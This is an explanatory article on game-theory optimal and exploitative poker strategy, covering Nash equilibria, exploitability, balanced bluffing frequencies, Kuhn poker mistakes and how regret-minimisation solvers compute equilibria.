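# Game-theory optimal and exploitative strategy in poker

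## What do "game-theory optimal" and "exploitative" mean in poker?

A game-theory optimal (GTO) player aims for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows the whole strategy in advance. An exploitative player studies a particular opponent's mistakes and chooses whatever strategy wins the most from them. These aims usually lead to different play. A GTO player forgoes some winnings against weak opponents by not adapting to their mistakes, while an exploitative player can lose heavily after misreading an opponent or when the opponent changes strategy. People who write poker programs face the same choice, which *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes as a tension between safety and exploitation.

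### A hand of two-player hold'em

Most of the exact results concern two-player, or "heads-up", Texas hold'em. Before the deal, both players put in forced bets called blinds. The dealer posts the small blind and the other player posts the big blind, which is usually twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards go face up on the table, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player not facing a bet can check (pass the turn) or bet. If neither player folds, the hand ends in a showdown, where both players show their cards and the better five-card hand wins the pot. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount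 up to their whole stack of chips.

Since the opponent's cards stay hidden, good players think about the opponent's range, which is all the hands the opponent could hold and the probability of each. There are 1,326 possible two-card holdings, or 169 types if only the ranks and whether the suits match count. Every action changes the probabilities. A player's own range matters just as much, because the opponent is making the same estimate. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3, a language model, re-raised with only its best hands in one common situation before the shared cards appeared. An alert opponent could therefore infer from any re-raise there that the model held one of those hands.

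Luck dominates single hands. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard deviation of one hand's result in the limit game as about five big blinds. A professional hopes to win about a twentieth of a big blind per hand from a weaker opponent. Over 10,000 hands that adds up to 500 big blinds, but the standard deviation of the total is also 500, so roughly one such professional in six would still be behind. For this reason players and researchers state results as averages, either in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) or in big blinds per hundred hands. The professional's average is 50 mbb/hand, or 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

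### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) defines a strategy over "information sets", which are groups of situations the player cannot tell apart because they differ only in hidden information, such as the opponent's cards. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, too many for anyone to write out a full strategy by hand.

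Once both players have chosen their strategies, only chance affects the results, so each player's average result per hand is a definite number. This average is the player's expected value, written u(s, t) for a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses t. With no house fee, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the opponent's expected value is −u(s, t). Games with this property are called zero-sum.

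A best response to an opponent's strategy t is a strategy s that maximizes u(s, t). Exploitative play aims for a best response, but finding one requires knowing t. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Each strategy in the pair is an equilibrium strategy, which poker players call a GTO strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected value is the same in every equilibrium. This is the value of the game, v, and it depends on the seat. For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy very close to equilibrium and put the dealer's value between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. The other seat's value is the negative of the dealer's, so even a perfect player loses on average in that seat against a perfect dealer. The players swap seats after every hand, so each player's average over the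 two seats is zero.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy can fall below this mark:

ex(s) = v − min u(s, t), with the minimum over all opposing strategies t.

The minimum is the result of s against its most damaging opponent. For example, a player who folds every hand loses half a big blind as dealer and, against a dealer who always raises, a whole big blind in the other seat. The average loss is 750 mbb/hand, which is also the player's exploitability because the game's value over both seats is zero. By comparison, the strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand.

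For exploitative play, the corresponding measure is the exploitation that s achieves against a particular t. It equals u(s, t) − v, the amount s wins beyond the value of the game.

### Why an equilibrium strategy carries a guarantee

Suppose s* and t* form a Nash equilibrium. The opponent cannot gain by leaving t*, and in a zero-sum game the opponent gains only what the player loses, so no opposing strategy can push the result of s* below u(s*, t*). Since s* is a best response to t*, the player also cannot earn more than u(s*, t*) against t*. The player can therefore guarantee this amount, and a competent opponent can prevent anything higher. This amount is v, and the exploitability of s* is zero.

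It remains to show that such a pair exists. The mathematician John von Neumann did this with the minimax theorem, which he proved in 1928 and then again, by a completely different route, in 1944, as Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts. In the notation above, the theorem is:

max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)] = v.

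On the left, the player commits to a strategy first and the opponent replies knowing exactly what it is. On the right, the opponent commits first. Going first is a handicap when players must choose definite actions. For example, someone who must announce a single throw in rock-paper-scissors loses every round. The two sides are equal because a strategy can be random, and a player who announces the right probabilities reveals nothing the opponent can use.

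There may be more than one equilibrium, but they all give the player the same result. Let s′ and t′ form a second equilibrium. Then u(s*, t*) ≤ u(s*, t′), because t* is the opponent's best reply to s*, and u(s*, t′) ≤ u(s′, t′), because s′ is the player's best reply to t′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the results are equal. A player can therefore learn one equilibrium strategy and use it without knowing which one the opponent has learned, or whether the opponent has learned any. The proof assumes exactly two players and money that moves only between them, so it does not cover games with a third player or a house fee.

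### The dilemma in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to throw each option at random with probability one third, and the value of the game is 0. The table shows the average result per round for this strategy and for always throwing paper.

| Strategy | Against always rock | Against equal thirds | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
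|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Even against a player who always throws rock, it averages one win, one loss and one tie every three rounds. Always throwing paper beats that player every round until they notice and switch to scissors, after which it loses every round.

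Real opponents have smaller faults. Suppose one throws rock 40 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly. Always throwing paper then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round, but its exploitability is still 1, so the player risks losing ten times as much per round as they gain. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* cites research in which people who had just won were slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw. Someone who has just lost to rock can therefore do a little better than break even by throwing paper.

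In rock-paper-scissors, no throw loses on average to an opponent who plays each throw a third of the time, so the only possible mistake is to use the throws in the wrong proportions. Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake. Poker also has what they call expected-value mistakes, which are actions that lose money even to an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy and never adjusts. An equilibrium strategy in poker can therefore win money without adapting to the opponent's mistakes.

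### How the two labels arose

Poker inspired von Neumann to develop game theory, according to Stanford's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game*. He wanted a mathematical account of bluffing. In his simplified poker, two players each receive a secret random number and bet a set amount on whose is higher. New Savanna's *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022) quotes the journalist Keith Romer's summary of the solution, which is that a player should bet the best hands and also a definite share of the very worst, depending on the size of the bet relative to the pot. A player who bluffs and calls at the right rates at least breaks even in the long run. The calculation justifies bluffing without considering the opponent's psychology. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, which covers full-scale poker with any number of players.

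Card players had meanwhile built up their own theory, based on opponents' errors. Its best-known statement is the "fundamental theorem of poker" of David Sklansky, a professional player and author of *The Theory of Poker*. It holds that you gain whenever opponents play a hand differently from the way they would have if they could see your cards, and you lose whenever you play differently from the way you would have if you could see theirs. Suppose a player with two nines sees an ace, a king and a ten arrive, and folds to a bet. The fold is sensible. But if the bettor held only the eight and seven of diamonds, with two diamonds on the table, the fold was a mistake by Sklansky's standard, because the player would have raised if the cards had been face up.

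An equilibrium strategy regularly makes "mistakes" by that standard, since it too acts without seeing the other hand, so making them doesn't mean a strategy is exploitable. Seeing the opponent's cards is also not quite enough to determine the best play. A bluff against a weak pair is right only if the opponent will fold, a complication that Sklansky later acknowledged. The best play depends on the opponent's strategy as well as their hand, and a player who knows that strategy looks for a best response to it.

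Computers made it possible to apply von Neumann's approach to real poker. The limit game took 900 processor-core-years to solve. The version of no-limit hold'em that researchers use for competitions has about 10^160 decision points by Johanson's count, too many to solve directly. Players instead use solvers, programs such as PioSOLVER that compute an approximate equilibrium for a specified situation. Scientific American describes professionals memorising the output for common situations and drawing general lessons from the rest.

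"GTO", short for "game theory optimal", became the everyday name for play of this kind. Strictly, the term could refer to much more, but Acevedo (2022) notes in *Exploring Modern Poker Theory* that poker players use it loosely as a synonym for Nash equilibrium. In practice, they often mean a solver's approximation to one. "Exploitative" then took its meaning by contrast. Card Player's *Head Games* defines exploitative play as a departure from optimal play that opens the player to exploitation in turn. In its example, a player with weak cards re-raises a habitual raiser, and a third player recognizes the tactic and raises again.

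### Optimal in the worst case

An equilibrium strategy is "optimal" in the sense that it has the best possible worst case, but it does not necessarily win the most. In *Game Theory*, a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Chen (2015) told students that GTO is "not necessarily the best way to play, even heads up". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best reply to someone who throws half rock and half scissors is to throw rock every time. In his Card Player column *GT-NO*, Sklansky grants that GTO cannot lose in the long run in a fair two-player game, but calls it a terrible idea for the games most readers play in, because it wins far less from weak opponents than a player could.

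Equilibrium play can win less than exploitative play even against the simplest opponent. Provost and colleagues matched their near-equilibrium program against an agent that always folds. The program won 64.6 big blinds per hundred hands, while raising every hand as dealer would have won 75. This is probably because equilibrium play folds some of the dealer's worst hands, which is correct against a real opponent but pointless against one that always folds.

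Caen and colleagues found a far wider gap in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. The equilibrium strategy won 0.018 big blinds per hand against one test opponent, a "maniac" that raised much too often, while a program they had trained to adapt won 0.839 on the same deals. The test favours adaptation, though, because they made the maniac by distorting the equilibrium only at points where it mixes several actions. Such errors lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy, but human beginners also make errors that do lose chips to it.

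According to Johanson, the right approach depends on what the player knows. In game theory, a player who knows the opponent's behaviour completely should play a best response. A player who knows nothing about the opponent, who may be perfectly rational, should play an equilibrium strategy, which Johanson calls "defensive". Poker players are nearly always between these two cases, with a few hundred observed hands and some idea of how people tend to play.

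## How does balanced betting leave an opponent nothing to gain?

An equilibrium strategy in poker has to include bluffs at a particular rate. A single bet on the final round shows where that rate comes from. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses this situation under the name "basic endgame" and gives an example from five-card stud, where each player has four cards face up and one face down. One player shows a five, six, seven and eight, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a hidden four or nine, which completes a straight, and loses with anything else. Both players know this, but only the first player knows what the hidden card is.

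### One bet on the final round

In the simplest version, the pot holds 1 unit and no more cards are to come. The bettor is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the caller always has a hand in between. The bettor can bet exactly 1 unit or check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. Facing a bet, the caller can call or fold, but not raise.

The money in the pot no longer belongs to either player, so we count only what each wins or loses from here on. The bettor gets 1 if the caller folds, 2 if the caller calls an unbeatable hand (the pot plus the caller's unit), and −1 if the caller calls a bluff. If the bettor checks a worthless hand instead, he or she gets 0.

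The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand, since checking wins 1 and betting wins at least that. The right frequency for betting the worthless hand is less obvious. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can fold to every bet, and the bettor averages 0.5. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller can call every time, and the bettor wins 2 half the time and loses 1 the other half, which also averages 0.5.

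Suppose instead that the bettor bluffs with a fraction f of the worthless hands. The bettor then averages 0.5 + 0.5f against a caller who always folds and 1 − 0.5f against one who always calls. Both averages equal 0.75 at f = 1/2. At any other f, one of these callers holds the bettor below 0.75. Bluffing with half of the worthless hands therefore gives the bettor the highest guaranteed average, which makes it the bettor's equilibrium strategy.

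### The two indifference conditions

A quicker method, which Ferguson and Ferguson call the indifference principle, works for any bet b into any pot P. If an opponent's optimal strategy mixes several actions, the player chooses a strategy that makes those actions equally profitable for the opponent.

Let q be the share of bluffs among the bettor's bets. A call wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against an unbeatable hand, while a fold gets 0. The caller is indifferent when

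q(P + b) − (1 − q)b = 0, which gives q = b/(P + 2b).

Now let c be the probability that the caller calls. A bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses b when the caller calls, while giving up gets 0. The bettor is indifferent about bluffing when

(1 − c)P − cb = 0, which gives c = P/(P + b).

Players call this second quantity the "minimum defence frequency". Card Player's *Blockers For Beginners* explains that an opponent can profit by betting any two cards against someone who defends less often than this. In a real game, both calls and raises count towards it.

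For a pot-sized bet, one bet in three is a bluff and the caller calls half the time. The bettor's unbeatable hands then earn an average of 1.5 times the pot and the worthless ones earn 0, so the bettor averages 0.75 of the pot overall and the caller gets the other 0.25. If each player put in half of the pot, the bettor's profit is 0.25 of the pot per hand, which is the value of this game.

| Bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | Worthless hands bet | Caller calls | Bettor's average share of the pot |
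|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 67% | 33% | 0.83 |

A bettor should bluff more often with larger bets, and less often when the pot is large compared with the bet. A large pot gives the caller better odds, so the caller will pay to see the bettor's hand even if bluffs are rare. Hawrilenko, a retired limit hold'em professional who taught this game at MIT, found it counterintuitive to bluff less at a large pot, since it seems more worth stealing.

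The bettor's share also grows with the bet. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) shows that a bettor who can choose any size up to the whole stack should always bet all of it, and that this is the bettor's only equilibrium strategy. The caller has more than one. If the largest possible bet is twice the pot, the caller can call a pot-sized bet anywhere from one half to two thirds of the time in equilibrium. Calling 60 percent of the time, for instance, makes the pot-sized bet worse for the bettor than the largest bet, with either hand.

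### The same result against every caller

Because of the indifference conditions, a balanced bettor doesn't need to predict what the caller will do. Suppose that in 100 hands, the bettor has 50 unbeatable hands and 50 worthless ones. The bettor makes a pot-sized bet with all the unbeatable hands and 25 of the worthless ones, and checks the other 25. This table shows what these hands win against three very different callers.

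| Caller | 50 unbeatable hands, bet | 25 worthless hands, bet | 25 worthless hands, checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Folds 60% of the time | 70 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Never folds | 100 | −25 | 0 | 75 |

A caller who folds more often loses less to the strong hands and more to the bluffs, and the two effects cancel exactly. The caller can therefore choose any folding rate without doing worse, provided the bettor doesn't react. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) overstates the point when it describes an equilibrium as one where any adjustment makes a player do worse. The caller stays at one half because the bettor could bluff more against someone who folded too often.

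The same holds with the roles reversed. Against a caller who calls half the time, the bettor averages 0.75 at any bluffing rate. But some departures from balanced play do cost money. For example, checking an unbeatable hand earns 1 instead of 1.5, whatever the bettor does with the other hands.

### Why balance belongs to the range

Balance is a property of the whole range of hands a player bets, not of any single hand. A bet with a worthless hand is a bluff, and the caller would always call if they could see the hand. The bluff works because the caller sees only the bet, which could come from any hand in the bettor's range.

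In Chen's version of the game, Rose draws one card from a full deck and wins at showdown if it is a spade. The pot and the bet are both $100, so she needs one bluff for every two spades, or six and a half bluffing cards for her thirteen spades. Chen suggests betting the hearts from the ace down to the nine, plus the eight of hearts half the time. Other non-spades would work just as well, since they all lose at showdown. Rose's rule is fixed except for the eight of hearts, but Colin can't see her card, so her bluffs look random to him.

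Rose still has to flip a coin to decide how to play the eight of hearts. More generally, a player has to randomise when no fixed division of the hands gives the right proportions. If Rose had only one kind of worthless hand, Colin would always call if she always bluffed with it and always fold if she never did. In equilibrium, randomising doesn't lower her expected winnings, because the actions she mixes have the same expected value.

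The right play for a hand also depends on which other hands both players could hold. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) illustrates this with numbered cards. When each player is equally likely to have any card from 1 to 10, the equilibrium strategy sometimes bets a 2 as a bluff and sometimes checks a 10 as a trap. When one player has only 1s and 10s and the other always has a medium card, the equilibrium changes, even though the betting rules are the same.

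### Where the simple formulas fail

Players often apply the minimum defence frequency to bets that don't fit the model. Poker Academy's *GTO vs exploitative poker* gives an example in which a player faces a bet of three quarters of the pot on the flop, the first three shared cards. The formula gives a defence frequency of 57 percent, but the solver's strategy continues with only 34 percent of hands.

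The article suggests that the bettor's range is unusually narrow, because the solver chooses this bet size with under 2 percent of hands. The final-round game shows how a strong range could have this effect. If at least two thirds of the bettor's hands are unbeatable, the bettor can bet the pot with every hand and still have too few bluffs to justify a call, so the caller should always fold and the bettor takes the whole pot.

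**Earlier betting rounds** change the bluffing rate. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a game with three rounds of pot-sized bets, where no later card changes who is ahead and the bettor has the winning hand a quarter of the time. This table shows what happens to 96 hands, 24 of them winning for the bettor, when the caller keeps calling.

| Round | Winning hands bet | Losing hands bet | Bluffs as a share of bets |
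|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 57 | 70% |
| Second | 24 | 30 | 56% |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 33% |

The formula's answer of one third is right only for the last bet. A player who calls the first bet hasn't reached a showdown and may have to pay twice more, so the bettor can bluff far more often at the start. Of the 81 hands bet in the first round, the bettor gives up on 27 before the second. This is one in three, exactly enough to make the first call break even. The caller still calls half the time in each round.

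With a pot-sized bet in each of three rounds, the bettor collects 84 percent of the original pot on average, compared with 37.5 percent from a single pot-sized bet. If the pot starts at $20, the three bets total $260, and a bettor who put in the whole $260 at once would collect only 48 percent.

**Weak hands that can still improve** also change both the calling and bluffing rates. Suppose the bettor's weak hand has a 20 percent chance of becoming the winner after a pot-sized bet, with no more betting to follow. A called bluff then loses 40 percent of the bet on average instead of all of it, so the bettor needs fewer folds. The caller has to call 57 percent of the time to remove the profit from bluffing, and bluffs make up 42 percent of the bettor's balanced range. When weak hands differ in their chances, Ferguson and Ferguson show that the bettor should bluff with those most likely to improve.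 The bettor needs to randomise only with hands on the border between betting and checking.

**A player's own cards** matter because nobody else can hold them. Players call this effect "card removal", and a card that makes certain opposing hands less likely is a "blocker". In an example from Card Player, an opponent makes a pot-sized bet on the final round with 76 possible strong hands and 38 bluffs. That is the balanced ratio, so a typical medium-strength hand breaks even by calling. But many of the bluffs are failed flush draws that contain the ace of spades. A caller with the ace of spades and the queen of hearts rules out about 12 of the strong hands and 16 of the bluffs. Bluffs then make up only 26 percent of the remaining hands, so the caller should fold. If the caller has the queen and nine of hearts instead, bluffs make up 36 percent, and the caller should call even though the hand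 is weaker.

In the stud example, the player with the kings may have a four or a nine face down, which makes the straight less likely. Ferguson and Ferguson find that, against a pot-sized bet, this player should always call with one of those cards and fold 61 percent of the time without one. Overall, the player still calls a bluff exactly half the time, but calls a bet made with the straight about 49 percent of the time.

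Chen warned that a caller who matches the formula but ignores card removal can be exploited. Bettors can use blockers too. In Chen's example from pot-limit Omaha, where players have four private cards, the shared cards make a flush possible. A player with the ace of that suit but no flush has a good bluff, because the opponent can't have the best flush.

### How solvers find the frequencies

Full poker combines these complications across many rounds and ranges, so nobody can solve its indifference conditions by hand. PokerNews describes solvers as fixing one player's strategy, finding the other player's best response, and then swapping roles, thousands of times. Taken literally, that procedure would cycle forever in the final-round game. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller does best by always folding. The bettor then does best by always bluffing, the caller by always calling, and the bettor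 by never bluffing, which restarts the cycle.

Many solvers avoid this problem by adjusting gradually, based on a quantity called regret. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have won so far by always choosing it, with the opponent's play unchanged. Suppose the bettor checks a worthless hand and the caller would have folded to a bet. A bluff would have won the pot, so the regret for bluffing goes up by 1. In the next repetition, the solver chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. For example, if the regret is 3 for bluffing and 1 for checking, the solver bluffs 75 percent of the time.

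The program plays both sides and repeats this process many times. The current strategies can keep cycling, because more bluffs lead to more calls, which lead to fewer bluffs. The solution is each side's average strategy over all the repetitions. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues explain why this works in a zero-sum game in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. If both players' average regret per repetition is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. Regret matching guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero, at worst in proportion to one over the square root of the number of repetitions.

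Poker has too many complete strategies for a program to track a regret for each one. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which instead tracks a regret for each action at each information set. It is "counterfactual" because it weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it. They proved that a player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information sets. The program can therefore improve each decision separately and still approach an equilibrium for the whole game. In a simplified version of limit hold'em that grouped similar hands together, two billion repetitions took less than 14 days on four processors.

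Bowling and colleagues solved the full limit game with CFR+, a faster version of CFR. Chen explained in his lecture that CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly against the crude early strategies can return as soon as it becomes useful. Programs also run faster if they update the players in turn, so that the second player responds to the first player's newest strategy. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that this routinely makes the calculation 10 to 100 times faster, though researchers still don't fully understand why.

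## What does a balanced strategy win from opponents who make mistakes?

How much a balanced strategy wins from an opponent's mistakes depends on whether they are frequency mistakes or expected-value mistakes. In the final-round game, a balanced bettor averages 0.75 of the pot whether the caller folds every time or never. Results like this encourage the common claim that equilibrium play can only break even. pokertrainer.se's *Should you play GTO or exploitative poker?* lists the claim as a misunderstanding and replies that it is true only against an opponent who also plays perfectly, but this reply doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. Both kinds can occur in a game with only three cards.

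### Kuhn poker

Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, devised a game small enough to solve completely. Each of two players puts in 1 chip and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet 1 chip or check. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can bet 1 chip or also check, which leads to a showdown. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. Nobody can raise, and the higher card wins at showdown.

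Kuhn found every equilibrium of this game. The table gives the probability of each bet and call.

| Card | First player bets | First player calls after checking | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | a | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | a + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player has an equilibrium strategy for every a from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one. At a = 0 the first player never bets, and at a = 1/3 they always bet the king. When a is above 0, the first player bets one jack for every three kings on average, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. The formula b/(P + 2b) gives the same share for a bet of 1 into a pot of 2.

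The next table shows the first player's average result in chips with each card against the second player's equilibrium strategy and two faulty versions of it. After checking, the first player folds the jack to a bet and calls with the king. With the queen, calling and folding do equally well here.

| First player's card and action | Against equilibrium | Against a player who always calls with the queen | Against a player who always calls with the jack |
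|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, bet | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Jack, check | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen, bet | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Queen, check | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King, bet | 7/6 | 3/2 | 5/3 |
| King, check | 7/6 | 7/6 | 7/6 |

For example, a player who bets the king against the equilibrium strategy wins 1 chip from the jack, which folds. The queen calls a third of the time, so the bet wins an average of 4/3 chips from it. Averaged over the two hands, the bet wins 7/6 chips.

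The first player is dealt each card a third of the time, so the value of the game to that player is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. The first player therefore loses an average of one chip every 18 hands, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

### Calling too often with the queen

Suppose the second player always calls a bet with the queen, instead of a third of the time, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. A bluff with the jack now does 1 chip worse than a check, and a bet with the king does 1/3 of a chip better. An equilibrium player bluffs with a fraction a of the jacks and bets a fraction 3a of the kings, so the change in the average result is

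(−1 × a + 1/3 × 3a)/3 = 0.

Every equilibrium strategy therefore still earns −1/18. The second player has made a serious mistake and pays nothing for it.

The first player's best response is to stop bluffing with the jack and always bet the king. This earns (−1 − 1/3 + 3/2)/3 = +1/18 of a chip per hand, an improvement of 1/9. However, the second player could exploit this strategy by starting to fold the queen.

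### Calling with the jack

Now suppose the second player calls a bet with the jack, which can never win, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium player's bluffs do no worse, because a first player who bets the jack can't be facing it. But the king wins 2 chips from the jack instead of 1. This happens when the first player has the king and the second player the jack, which is one deal in six, and the first player bets, which has probability 3a. The gain is

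1/6 × 3a × 1 = a/2 per hand.

At a = 0 the first player gains nothing, because they never bet and the second player never has a chance to make the mistake. At a = 1/3 the gain is 1/6, which raises the first player's average from −1/18 to +1/9. The first player doesn't need to notice the mistake or change strategy to get this gain.

A best response still wins more. Because the opponent now calls with the jack, the best response always bets the king and also bets the queen, which no equilibrium strategy does. This earns 2/9 per hand, so the most profitable equilibrium strategy captures three fifths of the gain available from exploitation.

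### Which mistakes pay

Extra calls with the queen cost the second player nothing because every equilibrium strategy leaves that player indifferent between calling and folding. Other mistakes can lose money against some equilibrium strategies but not others. A mistake that loses money against at least one equilibrium strategy is a gift. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) uses that term for what an opponent gives away.

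*Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) defines a mistake more narrowly than poker players do, as an action that no equilibrium strategy takes. The second player in Kuhn poker can make four such mistakes. This table shows what each costs per hand if the second player makes it at every opportunity.

| Second player's action | Cost | At a = 0 | At a = 1/6 | At a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the jack | a/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
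| Folds the king to a bet | a/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Bets the queen after a check | (1 − 3a)/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Checks the king after a check | (1 + 3a)/18 | 1/18 | 1/12 | 1/9 |
| Bluffs with the jack at any rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls with the queen at any rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find what an equilibrium player wins from an opponent, we multiply the cost of each mistake by how often the opponent makes it, then add these up. A second player who acts at random makes each of the four mistakes half the time. At a = 1/6, these mistakes cost the player 4 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. The equilibrium player gains from the mistakes starting with the first hand, whereas an exploitative player has to find them before using them.

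The zeros in the last two rows assume that the equilibrium player never adjusts. *A Pile of Non-Mistakes* (Galfond, 2026) describes players who learn from a solver that a frightening bluff-raise on the final round breaks even, and so never make it. They do the same in many similar situations. Each choice loses nothing in the solver's calculations, but together they leave the players' range with too few bluffs, which a reasonably sharp human opponent can notice.

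### The choice among equilibrium strategies

All the first player's equilibrium strategies guarantee −1/18, but they gain different amounts from the second player's mistakes. With a high a, the first player bets the king more often and profits from bad calls. With a low a, the first player checks the king more often and profits when the second player then bets the queen.

*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows the effect in a small tournament that included three equilibrium strategies, with *a* equal to 0, 1/6 and 1/3. Against an opponent who acted at random, they won 111, 138 and 166 thousandths of a chip per hand over both seats. Another opponent avoided "dominated" actions, such as calling with the jack, which are never better than an alternative whatever the other player does. Against this opponent the order reversed, and the strategies won 55, 34 and 13 thousandths.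 The opponent still bet the queen, which loses the most when *a* is 0.

A third opponent also never bet the queen but otherwise chose at random. All three equilibrium strategies won exactly nothing from it, so the claim that GTO only breaks even holds for this opponent. It finished with the highest average winnings in the tournament, 43 thousandths of a chip compared with 33 to 36 for the equilibrium strategies, because it won more from the weak players.

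A program that computes an equilibrium without regard to mistakes may choose a poor one. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with a guessing game. Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins a penny if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a penny. Standard software returned an equilibrium in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift, but always guesses heads if she does. Bob can then hide the coin tails up and give her a penny, knowing she will guess wrong. She still gets a penny, which is more than the half penny the game is worth, so her strategy is unexploitable. But she would have earned a penny and a half on average by guessing at random after the gift.

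A "proper" equilibrium assumes that opponents sometimes err but make costly mistakes far less often than cheap ones. The method first maximizes the cost of the opponent's cheapest mistake. In Kuhn poker this gives a = 1/6, where all four mistakes cost 1/12. This choice suits a player who doesn't know which mistakes to expect. A player who knows that the opponent calls with the jack does better with a = 1/3 and remains unexploitable.

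Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014), in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, measured how much the choice of equilibrium matters in larger games, including Leduc hold'em. They tested equilibrium strategies against unfinished computer strategies and a model of human error. For each opponent, they calculated the most and least profitable equilibrium strategies and found a significant difference. Several methods for choosing a sensible equilibrium, including the proper equilibrium, usually came close to the best. The simplest method, which picks the equilibrium strategy that wins the most from an opponent who plays at random, did about as well as the others. In Kuhn poker it would choose a = 1/3, which wins nothing from a player whose only fault is betting the queen.

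Ganzfried objects in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that these methods guard against mistakes the opponent may not have made. He proposes choosing a strategy based on the mistakes visible in the betting so far, and assuming the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible.

Researchers who test programs against an equilibrium opponent also have to choose which equilibrium to use, and the choice is sometimes arbitrary. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a program to exploit weak play, uses a = 1/3 in Kuhn poker. A program that always bet the queen as second player would lose nothing by doing so against this opponent. The learning algorithm studied in *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) settled on a = 0.18, and changing one of the algorithm's settings moved that value slightly.

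The first player in Kuhn poker can choose among several equilibrium strategies because the bet equals the ante. Kuhn showed that if the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has only one equilibrium strategy and always bets the king. If the bet is larger than the ante, up to twice its size, the first player never bets the king.

### From three cards to a full deck

Hardly anyone would call with the jack in Kuhn poker, since it obviously can't win. Costly mistakes are harder to recognise in larger games. Ganzfried counted them in versions with more cards. With 100 cards, 93 of each player's 400 possible actions are mistakes by his definition. Dominance rules out only two actions for the first player and three for the second, such as calling with the lowest card or folding the highest. To find the other mistakes, a player has to know the equilibrium.

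With 100 cards, nearly a quarter of actions are mistakes, compared with three of the first player's twelve actions and four of the second player's in the original game, so these counts don't show that mistakes make up a larger share of actions in bigger games. But a hand of hold'em has up to four betting rounds, often with several possible bet sizes, so players have many more chances to go wrong. An early mistake can also lead to further ones in a larger pot.

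GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker-solving software, argues on these grounds that equilibrium play profits from every human opponent. In its example, reported by PokerNews, a player in the big blind re-raises only with two aces and just calls with other premium hands. Although the player in the small blind keeps to the equilibrium strategy and doesn't exploit this, the big blind still loses money. Two kings, two queens or an ace and king would earn more by sometimes re-raising, and the aces don't earn anything extra to make up for it.

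The article on pokertrainer.se makes a similar argument about a "nit", a very cautious player, who bets the final round only with aces or kings. An equilibrium player who sometimes calls that bet loses money on those calls. But the nit loses far more through cautious mistakes in other hands, so judging equilibrium play by the final bet alone is misleading.

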